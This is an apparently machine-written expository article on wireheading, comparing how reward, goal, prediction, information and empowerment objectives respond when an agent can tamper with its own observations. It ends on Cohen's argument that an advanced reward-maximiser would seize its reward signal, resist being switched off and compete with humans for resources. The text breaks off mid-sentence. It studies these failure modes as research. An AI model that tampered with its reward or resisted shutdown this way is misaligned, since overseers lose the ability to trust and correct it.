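# Which objectives stay stable when an agent can alter its own inputs

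## What can go wrong when an agent controls what it observes?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its objective is the quantity it tries to maximize. Its designers usually care about something in the world, such as a warm room or a parcel on the right doorstep, but the agent has only its sensors to go by. Those sensors are physical objects, so an agent that can move, heat, cover or reprogram things may be able to do the same to them. Once it does, a good score no longer means that the room is warm or that the parcel has arrived.

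How much can go wrong depends on the agent's objective. An agent that collects reward would use a rigged sensor differently from one that tries to learn about its surroundings, and some objectives may give an agent no reason to rig its sensors. An objective is stable if an agent that maximises it keeps pursuing what the designers meant the objective to track, even after gaining the power to alter its own inputs.

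Suppose a household thermostat reads a single wall thermometer and can either run the heating or switch on a small lamp that shines on the thermometer. Its owner wants the room at 21 °C, but the lamp can raise the reading without warming the room. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine a more serious case, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

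### The loop of actions and observations

In the standard model, an agent takes an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The sequence so far, $h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$, is the history. An agent that cannot see the state of the world directly can reason only from its history, so *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines utility as a function $u(h_t)$ that gives a number to each history.

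The agents in their survey do not know which environment they are in. Each one keeps a list of hypotheses with a weight on each, and after every observation it raises the weights of the hypotheses that made that observation likely and lowers the others (Bayes' rule). To plan, the agent considers a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, and works out the utility it can expect:

$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma_k\, u(h_k)\right]$$

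The factors $\gamma_k$ discount the distant future, and the expectation averages over possible future observations, weighted by probability. The agent then follows the policy with the highest value.

In a one-step version of the thermostat example, the thermostat's utility is 1 if the next reading is within a degree of 21 and 0 otherwise. The heating fails on one evening in ten, so running it has an expected utility of 0.90. The lamp fails one time in a hundred, so switching it on has an expected utility of 0.99. The thermostat therefore switches on the lamp, which is the correct choice under a utility function that depends only on the reading.

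The loop places the agent outside the world, with actions going out through one channel and observations coming in through another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to somebody playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. A real agent and its channels are part of the world it acts on. Much of the formal work keeps the loop anyway and adds tampering as another kind of action. Ring and Orseau do this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", an imagined device that the agent programs to rewrite observations before they reach it.

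### Entropy and mutual information

Two of the five objectives need some information theory, and a coin is enough to explain it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, so its entropy is 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$:

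$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. A caller who is always right conveys 1 bit. A caller who gets it wrong one time in ten conveys 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A caller who ignores the coin and calls "heads" or "tails" at random conveys nothing, although the calls are just as hard to predict as the coin.

### Five objectives

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, note that most agent designs work in three steps: update the agent's knowledge of what its actions lead to, evaluate those consequences against an objective, and choose an action. Researchers can therefore swap the objective without changing the rest of the agent, which lets them compare very different objectives.

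A reward-maximising agent tries to collect the largest possible sum of rewards. The reward $r_t$ arrives as one component of the observation, so the utility at each step is just

$$u(h_t) = r_t$$

A goal-seeking agent tries to make its history pass a test. Ring and Orseau compute the test from observations alone:

$$u(h_t) = g(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

Here $g$ equals 1 at the step where the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the goal's value.

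A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever its forecast of its next observation comes true:

$$u(h_t) = 1 \text{ if } o_t = \hat{o}_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The forecast $\hat{o}_t$ is the observation that the agent's model rates most probable.

An information-seeking agent tries to reduce its uncertainty about which world it is in. If $w_t$ stands for the weights on its hypotheses after step $t$, its utility is the drop in their entropy:

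$$u(h_t) = H(w_{t-1}) - H(w_t)$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, and no uncertainty remains. If it lands heads, the odds become two to one that it is two-headed, and 0.918 bits remain. The probability of tails is one in four, so the expected gain from a toss is 0.311 bits, which is also the mutual information between the toss and the type of coin.

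Unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, an entropy-seeking agent prefers observations that it finds improbable, whether or not they teach it anything. One version has the utility $-\log \xi(h_t)$, where $\xi(h_t)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the history. Aslanides and colleagues point out that the two agents behave alike in a world without chance, because anything the agent failed to predict must be something it did not know. They can behave differently when the world is noisy. Once an agent is sure that a coin is fair, every further toss still has 1 bit of entropy, but the information gain is zero.

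Empowerment, the last of the five, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the one-step form, for an agent in state $s$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; O_{t+1}\mid s)$$

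The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. A thermostat that can turn the heating on or off, and then reliably reads "warm" or "cold", has 1 bit of empowerment. If the reading is wrong one time in ten, whether the heating is on or off, its empowerment falls to 0.531 bits, by the same calculation as for the careless caller. If the heating is broken, its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, equate zero empowerment with the agent's death.

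Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Researchers also compute empowerment over sequences of several actions.

### Three tests

Sensor tampering, as in the lamp example, means changing what the sensors report without changing the thing they are meant to measure. Environment simplification means making the surroundings easier to predict or control, or moving somewhere that already is. Self-degradation means an agent's own actions cause it to lose its ability to perceive, learn or act.

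An agent can fail any one of these and pass the others. The thermostat with the lamp tampers with its sensor, but it leaves the room as complicated as before and stays in working order itself. If the thermostat instead had the prediction objective and controlled the door and the blinds, it could lock the door and lower the blinds so that no draught or sunshine made its forecasts wrong. Its thermometer would remain accurate, but the room would be useless to its owner. Salge and colleagues observe that drives that reward predictability often lead agents to settle in stable, easily predictable environments, unless the designer adds something to counteract this tendency.

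Self-degradation can also occur alone, without any role for the sensors or the complexity of the surroundings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each use of it has an even chance of ending the interaction for good, after which the agent receives nothing. The weight on reward halves at every step, starting from one half. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the better of these two policies keeps the agent running. If the signs are reversed, so that the rewards are −1 and −2, the values become −1 and −2/3. The better policy is now the one that is likely to end the interaction soon, because receiving nothing is better than a steady loss.

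### Observations and states

An observation-based objective depends only on what the agent observes, so two situations that look the same score the same. A state-based objective depends on the state of the world, as the agent's model estimates it. Under the observation-based objective, the lamp was worth 0.99 and the heating 0.90. If the thermostat's utility depends instead on the temperature of the room, and its model includes the fact that the lamp warms only the thermometer, the heating is still worth 0.90. The lamp is worth nothing, because the model predicts that the room will be cold.

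The result depends heavily on the model. A thermostat whose model did not distinguish the air at the thermometer from the air in the room would go back to using the lamp. A state-based utility function is also not enough by itself, since *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs an agent that has one and still deludes itself.

The reward, goal and prediction formulas above are all observation-based. Information gain is harder to classify because the agent computes it from observations, but it measures a change in beliefs about the world behind them. Empowerment can be defined over observations or over states. The formula above measures capacity from actions to observations, whereas *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines it as a capacity from actions to future states. *Multi-Agent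 Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a mathematical "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. Two papers on empowerment may therefore study objectives that respond quite differently to tampering.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

An optimal agent is an idealised agent that exactly maximises its stated objective. It may know little about the world, but it makes the best possible use of what it has observed. No computer can run the most general agents of this type, and Aslanides and colleagues describe the agents in their survey as models of rational behaviour, without claiming that they are efficient or practical. A trained agent, by contrast, comes from a learning algorithm and may fail to maximise the objective that its designers trained it on.

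Arguments about incentives concern the optimal agent. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. Turning on the lamp meets both conditions. A particular trained thermostat can depart from the theory in either direction. If it never tried the lamp during training, it may never learn what the lamp does. Even a thermostat trained on the room's true temperature may learn to use the lamp if the lamp and the heating always came on together during training.

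### Tampering with a measurement and exploiting a bad one

Suppose the owner checks the thermometer only at seven in the evening. A thermostat that lets the room freeze all day and starts the heating at six exploits a badly chosen measure, but it leaves the thermometer alone, and the reading at seven is true. According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering pushes the relationship between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task outside the range the designer intended, while other kinds of gaming leave that relationship intact.

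The words "that matter for the task" are necessary because a sensor can still be accurate about something else after an agent tampers with its input. A camera with a photograph in front of it accurately shows the photograph, and a thermometer under a lamp accurately gives its own temperature, but the thermometer's reading no longer indicates the temperature of the room. The same paper treats an agent's rewriting of the program that turns observations into reward as a separate problem.

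The two faults need different fixes. Checking the thermometer at random hours would end the cold afternoons but would not fix the problem with the lamp. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the remedy for tampering is an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

Both faults resemble Goodhart's law in economics, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* lists four ways this can happen. The measure may be only loosely correlated with the goal, as height is with skill at basketball. The correlation may fail at extreme values. It may not be causal, as when people carry umbrellas on rainy days but carrying one does not bring rain. Or other agents may manipulate the measure on purpose. The paper leaves open whether seizing the reward signal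 is one of these four or a fifth.

That seizure is usually called wireheading. The term goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner (1954) described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, in which rats worked energetically and persistently to send current through electrodes in their own brains. Science fiction writers later called people with such implants "wireheads", and AI researchers borrowed the term for machines.

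*Defining AI wireheading* defines wireheading in machines as an agent manipulating a narrow channel intended to measure its goal, instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. This definition depends heavily on the word "narrow". If a system is asked to raise air pressure across the world and builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer, it is plainly wireheading. If the domes grow until each one covers a town, the system is doing at least part of the job, and no particular size marks the point where the tampering stops.

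## How do the five kinds of objective compare in the simplest formal setting?

Ring and Orseau compared four of the five objectives in otherwise similar agents, each able to write a program that changed its observations before the agent received them. They argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would end up using such a program, but that an agent seeking knowledge would not use it consistently.

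### Agents that start from every possible program

All four agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as a computer program that reads actions and prints observations. It starts with every such program and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs count for more. It then drops any program that an observation contradicts. As Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, no computer could run AIXI, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish running, so the search through them cannot end.

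Ring and Orseau allow other starting weights. They use deterministic programs and write $\rho(h)$ for the combined weight of those consistent with the history $h$. If an agent starts with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 on four programs, and its first observation contradicts the heaviest program, $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/2.

To choose an action, the agent works out two quantities:

$$v_t(h) = \gamma(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

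Here $|h|$ is the number of steps in the history, and $ha$ is the history followed by the action $a$. The equation on the left adds the utility of the current step to the value of the best next action. The equation on the right averages over what the agent might observe next. The horizon function $\gamma(t,k)$ is the weight that an agent planning at step $t$ puts on the utility it will get at step $k$.

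The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Horizon function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward $r_t$, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
| Goal | 1 at the step where it reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction | 1 if its forecast was right, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 at exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

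The knowledge agent counts only its utility $m$ steps from now. That utility is highest when $\rho(h)$ is lowest, which happens when the agent's observations have ruled out as much of the starting weight as possible. Strictly, this formula makes it an entropy-seeking agent, but seeking entropy is equivalent to seeking information in a world of deterministic programs.

### The delusion box

The environment in this setting has two parts. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and a delusion box then applies a function $d_t$ to it, so the agent receives

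$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes $d_t$ itself. Each of its actions is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. A thermostat with such a box could send it the program "output 21, whatever the input". Nothing in the inner environment can read or block the program. Ring and Orseau chose this simplification to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The real-world counterpart they give is an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

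The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. The arguments assume that it has already explored enough to assign a high enough probability to the box existing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* uses a later version in which the function alters only the reward. The function is part of the state of the world, so an agent tampers by bringing about a state with a different function.

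### When the box pays: reward and goals

In Statement 1, Ring and Orseau argue that the reward agent will program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be its credence that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect honest reward when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

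$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that earns 0.6 honestly, the threshold is 1/1.4, or 0.71. One that earns nothing honestly would switch at 0.5, and one that earns 0.9 would have to be 91% sure. The threshold rises with honest earnings because an agent that already earns more has less to gain from the box.

These thresholds are upper limits, because both estimates are unfavorable to using the box. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent switches as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.6. The agent may also be able to try the box without giving up its honest reward, because it sends the program alongside an ordinary action. In that case, if a useless program does no harm, any credence above zero is enough for the agent to try.

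The same comparison gives a much lower threshold for the goal agent in Statement 2. Suppose a delivery robot reaches its goal by observing the right door number, then a parcel on the step, then the sound of a doorbell. That is a string of $k = 3$ observations. Doing the job properly takes $l = 8$ steps. The horizon function halves the value of the goal with each step of delay, so having the box produce the three observations is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-3}$, and making the delivery is worth at most $2^{-8}$. The robot will use the box once

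$$p > 2^{k-l} = 2^{-5} = \frac{1}{32}$$

A credence of just over 3% is enough to make the robot abandon the delivery.

Much of this result comes from the steep discount. If each step of delay reduced the goal's value by only 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of $0.99^5$, or 0.95. The box would offer the robot no advantage if there were no discount and the honest route were certain to succeed, or if the honest route were as short as the string. The box helps the goal agent only as a shortcut, so the agent's behaviour depends on how long the real task takes and how steeply its designers have made it discount delayed goals.

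### Predictions and knowledge

The argument for Statement 3, which concerns the prediction agent, depends on how many mistakes a good forecaster makes. Suppose only two observations are possible. The agent forecasts the one that carries more of the remaining weight, so every wrong forecast eliminates at least half of that weight. If the true program started with a weight of 1/1024, the agent can make about ten mistakes before it finds the program, because $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$.

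The agent needs fewer mistakes to discover that there is a box. Many programs contain one, and together they have more weight than the true program alone. If their combined weight is 1/8, about three mistakes are enough. Ring and Orseau argue that once programs with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will make the box output something predictable, such as an endless run of zeros, and so avoid the other seven mistakes.

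There is an incentive to use the box, but it is limited. In this deterministic world an honest forecaster makes about ten mistakes and then no more, so even a small penalty for each use of the box would eventually outweigh the seven mistakes it prevents. A realistic environment would take a much longer program to describe, and the number of mistakes grows with the length of the program. If the world contains true randomness, the forecaster never stops making mistakes, so the box continues to be useful.

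The same weights show why the knowledge agent behaves differently. If it used the box permanently, $\rho(h)$ could not fall below 1/8, because every program with a box would produce exactly the observations the agent had chosen, and the agent could rule out none of them. By watching the inner environment instead, it can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards 1/1024. A utility of −1/1024 is better than one of −1/8, so, according to Statement 4, the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It may still use the box occasionally, because a single successful trial would rule out all the programs without a box, which hold seven-eighths of the starting weight.

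Orseau gave a more intuitive explanation in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A reward is easy to fake, but an agent cannot supply itself with new knowledge, because it "already knows what it would introduce". He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective with this property.

### How strong the four arguments are

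Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He adds that they do not depend on AIXI's way of weighting programs, and that they still hold if the agent settles on a single best model that includes chance. The case against the reward agent is therefore fairly robust, since it assumes only that the box works and that the honest reward is below the maximum.

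Statement 4 has a larger gap. Its agent already knows which program is true and can foresee the result of every action. Only its score still uses $\rho$, the weights of an agent that started out ignorant. The statement therefore describes the best plan for gathering knowledge from the viewpoint of someone who already knows the answers. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

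Orseau partly closed this gap in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that the learning agent eventually performs as well as possible for a certain class of horizon functions. He later told MIRI that the agent in that proof works only in deterministic environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that Statement 4 also requires the box to be deterministic, so that its programs cannot generate random observations. If they could, the agent would have an endless supply of improbable observations without looking at the world. The information-seeking agent that Orseau et al. define in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* avoids this problem because it does not count noise as information.

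Of the three agents that use the box, only the reward agent can still observe its environment. It needs to rewrite just one number, so it can leave the rest of its observation alone. The goal and prediction agents have to replace the observation itself, so they can no longer see what is around them. This difference matters once something in the environment can alter or delete the agent, a possibility that Ring and Orseau consider in Statements 5 to 7.

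### Five stations

Empowerment does not appear in any of the four statements. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) has since connected it with AIXI by showing that one term in Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, can be read as a form of empowerment. A much smaller example is enough to compare all five objectives.

Suppose that at each step an agent goes to one of five stations, chooses a bit (0 or 1), and then sees a bit:

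- MACHINE shows a 1 with a fixed probability, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. The agent considers the two equally likely. Its own bit has no effect.
- LAMP turns a lamp on if the agent chose 1 and off if it chose 0. A sensor then reports the state of the lamp and is right 90% of the time.
- CLOSET always shows a 0.
- STATIC shows the result of a fair coin toss.
- BOX shows whatever bit the agent chose.

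The reward is the bit that the agent sees. The agent knows everything about this setup except the machine's bias. The table gives the value of each station on the first step, with the agent choosing its bit as well as it can. It also includes entropy, which an entropy-seeking agent maximises.

| Station | Reward | Prediction accuracy | Information gain (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
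|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACHINE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0 | 1 |
| LAMP | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| CLOSET | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STATIC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BOX | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The information gain at MACHINE comes from applying Bayes' rule once. Whichever bit appears, the odds between the two biases move from 1:1 to 4:1. The agent's uncertainty drops from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.278 bits. The agent can't learn anything at the other stations because it already knows how they work.

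The empowerment calculation keeps the agent at one station and measures how much its choice of bit can affect what it sees there. If the calculation also counted the choice of station, every station would score the same, since the agent could always go to BOX next and see whichever bit it chose. At BOX, the chosen bit determines which of two readings the agent sees. Salge and colleagues show that in such a deterministic case empowerment is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can bring about, so empowerment at BOX is $\log_2 2 = 1$.

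### What each agent chooses

The reward agent goes to BOX, chooses 1 and stays there. BOX gives it only 0.1 more reward per step than LAMP, entirely because the lamp's sensor is faulty. With a perfect sensor the two stations would tie, and the agent would have no reason to prefer tampering. A harder honest task would increase the advantage of tampering. If LAMP were out of order, the agent would choose between a guaranteed reward at BOX and an average of 0.5 at MACHINE or STATIC (or 0.8 at MACHINE, if it learned that the machine favoured 1).

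For a goal, everything depends on the wording. An agent whose goal is to see a 1 also chooses BOX, where it is certain to succeed. If the goal is for the lamp to be on, and the lamp is off at the start, the agent chooses LAMP. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for each kind of agent, in both cases an expected value:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a\,], \qquad V_{\text{state}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid a\,]$$

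Here $r$ is the reward the agent observes and $s$ is the state of the world. Both expectations use the agent's beliefs about what the action $a$ will lead to. The expectation on the right does not include $r$. If $u(s)$ is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, LAMP is worth 1 and BOX is worth 0. The sensor will read "off" one time in ten, but this does not lower the value of turning the lamp on.

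BOX and CLOSET tie under the prediction objective. At BOX the agent tampers with what it sees, and at CLOSET it retreats to a place where nothing happens. If BOX were removed, the reward agent would go back to operating the lamp, but the prediction agent would move into the closet, so preventing sensor tampering would not make it useful. Nor would it leave the closet to learn about the machine, because even an agent that knew the bias exactly could predict only 80% of the machine's bits.

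The empowerment-maximising agent also prefers BOX, because it values being able to see either bit on demand and the lamp's sensor interferes with that. It does not care which bit it sees. If the calculation instead measures the agent's influence on the lamp itself, LAMP scores 1 bit, because the switch always works, and BOX scores 0.

Only the information-seeking agent strictly prefers MACHINE, because it is the only station with anything left to discover. The entropy-seeking agent is initially indifferent between MACHINE and STATIC, which each offer 1 bit. If it tries MACHINE first and sees a 1, it expects another 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the entropy of the machine's next bit falls to 0.904 bits. The same happens if the first bit is a 0. STATIC still offers a full bit, so the entropy-seeking agent moves there and never has a reason to return, even though it is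 only 80% sure which way the machine is biased. The information-seeking agent stays at MACHINE, because a second try there is still worth 0.182 bits and STATIC is worth nothing.

The agent's preference fades as it learns. When the odds on the machine's bias reach about a thousand to one, another try would gain it roughly a thousandth of a bit. Once it knows the bias, the information gain is zero at every station, so the agent is indifferent between all five and has no reason to use or avoid BOX.

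*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with simulations of many of these agents, shows this indifference. The agents explored a 10 × 10 grid containing one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In one version, they knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once the information-seeking agent found it, no action had any value left, so the agent wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. After 200 steps, the information-seeking agent had visited 77% of the grid on average, and the entropy-seeking agents about 66%. The wandering may explain much of this difference, and the results varied a great deal between runs.

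### Danger, cost and finding the box

Nothing at the five stations can harm the agent, but suppose each use of BOX had a 1% chance of permanently breaking the agent. Over 100 steps, a reward agent that always chose BOX would collect a total of 63.4 on average, while one that always chose LAMP would collect 90. A small risk can therefore outweigh the advantage of tampering if the honest alternative is nearly as good and the agent plans far enough ahead.

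The example also has no penalty for moving between stations. If each use of BOX carried a penalty of 0.15, the reward agent would return to LAMP, but it would still use BOX at any penalty below 0.1. Even the slightest penalty would make the prediction agent move to CLOSET. It would also keep the information-seeking agent away from BOX once that agent had learned everything, although the slightest side benefit would lead it to use BOX.

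The largest omission is uncertainty about BOX, which the agent knows about from the beginning. Suppose instead that BOX might be a dud that always shows a 0, and that the reward agent can find out by trying it once. If BOX works, the agent gains 0.1 on each of the next 100 steps, or 10 in total. If it is a dud, the agent loses the 0.9 it could have expected from LAMP on that step. If $p$ is the agent's credence that BOX works, the trial is worth making when $10p > 0.9(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 0.083. The general threshold for an agent with an honest reward of 0.9 was 0.91, but that calculation left out the value of finding out whether BOX works.

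Uncertainty about BOX changes the information-seeking agent's choice as well. If the agent thinks BOX is as likely to work as not, it can find out by choosing a 1 and looking at the result. This gives it one bit of information, compared with 0.278 bits at MACHINE, so it tries BOX first. It then goes to MACHINE because it can learn nothing more from BOX, but an observer who saw only the first step would mistake it for a tamperer.

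A real agent may also fail to find the box or to plan a route to it. *AIXIjs* includes a maze with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$. The simulated reward agent planned only six steps ahead. It searched for the ordinary dispenser until the tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile.

Starting beliefs can keep an agent from exploring at all. AIXI need not learn to act optimally if its initial weights are bad enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard example, a "dogmatic prior", which makes an agent nearly certain that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some fixed policy. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never learns that it was wrong. In a simulation of the same idea in *AIXIjs*, the agent believed that the squares next to it were probably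 traps, although the maze had none. It stayed in its corner for the entire run and lost a point at every step. Such an agent would not use a delusion box on the next square, however much reward the box could give it.

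## Why would a reward-maximising agent take over its reward signal?

Ring and Orseau's reward agent uses the delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists, but they don't explain where that confidence would come from. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent cannot tell from its experience alone whether reward follows a good outcome or only the signal that reports one. A capable agent has reason to test which is true, and it will find that reward follows the signal.

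### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

In the main example, a magic box correctly reports how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which removes the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models of reward that the agent might form. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera reads. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both models fit every past reward equally well.

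The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Making the box more accurate would not change this, since it is already perfectly accurate.

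The operators could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody is pressing the button", which also fits the new data. But the extra clause makes the proximal model more complicated, and he would like to see research on whether designers could use such tricks to make that model implausible from the start.

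### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and plans rationally with them in mind.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing one model against the other costs it little.
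5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. It can beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen adds an assumption he had missed, that the agent can test which of its two models is correct. An agent that knew it had stopped receiving rewards could not run this test. It would have to hedge between the models by guarding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it while also working to raise the number on the box.

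The assumption about bias carries the most weight. Suppose the box shows 0.7, and preparing the paper costs the agent one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, a sheet with a 1 on it adds 0.3 to every later reward, or 300 over 1,000 steps. Leaving aside the chance that somebody takes the paper away, the test is worthwhile if the agent's credence $p$ in the proximal model satisfies

$$300p > 0.7, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.0023$$

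An agent that plans well and can test its models at little loss therefore needs to give the proximal model only a small initial weight for testing to be worthwhile. But if the agent halves a model's weight for every extra bit of description, as AIXI does, a proximal model nine bits longer than the distal one would fall below that threshold. Even if the agent plans a million steps ahead, a difference of 19 bits is enough to rule out testing.

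Cohen accepts that a chess-playing agent would probably have such a bias, because the model "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than one that describes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. But he argues that an agent doing useful work in the world must model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. This argument is convincing for the magic box, where the models differ only in which object carries the number, but less so for a simple goal whose signal passes through a lot of machinery.

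Cohen treats both this assumption about bias and the one about rational planning as uncertain. For agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem, he allows a 25% chance that the bias assumption fails in at least 35% of cases, and a 40% chance that the planning assumption fails in at least 40%. He deliberately chose figures that favour a good outcome, and warns readers not to infer from them which assumption he doubts more.

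Some critics reject the argument because they think advanced agents will not try to maximise reward, and so will not form hypotheses about its source. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must use the early tries to work out what produces a high score, then pursue that. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to apply it elsewhere too, though this is the more doubtful part of his reply.

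### Why the agent would not stop at the sheet of paper

Once the agent knows that its reward follows the camera, it could hold up the paper and do nothing else. But people would probably object. Suppose that at each step they have a 1% chance of switching the agent off for good. Over 10,000 steps, it would collect about 100 in reward by holding up the paper, compared with 7,000 for doing its job. If it could first reduce the risk to one in a million per step, it would collect about 9,950, and at one in ten million, about 9,995.

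Because of those last 45 points, Cohen expects the agent to keep securing the signal even when it is already fairly safe. Its objective does not penalise using energy or effort, so the agent gains from anything that makes future reward slightly more certain. A comet might hit the camera, for example, so the agent has a reason to build a defence against comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen thinks they would lose a contest for it against a sufficiently advanced agent.

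Cohen's interviewer objected that an agent this capable could more easily hack its own memory so that the reward always read 1. Cohen answered that people could still overwrite the memory or turn off the computer, so the agent would also have to protect the computer. He doesn't expect other advanced agents to restrain it if they also maximise reward, because it could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

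The same numbers imply that an agent too weak to protect the signal should keep doing its job. Cohen also doubts that his argument applies to such agents. Good behaviour by a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same objective would behave.

### True reward and observed reward

Cohen's agent has to create its own false signal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a simpler problem, in which some situations give false rewards from the start and the agent may find one by chance. In their example, a household robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor.

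They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which the designers care about, and a corruption function $C_s$, which determines what the agent receives instead:

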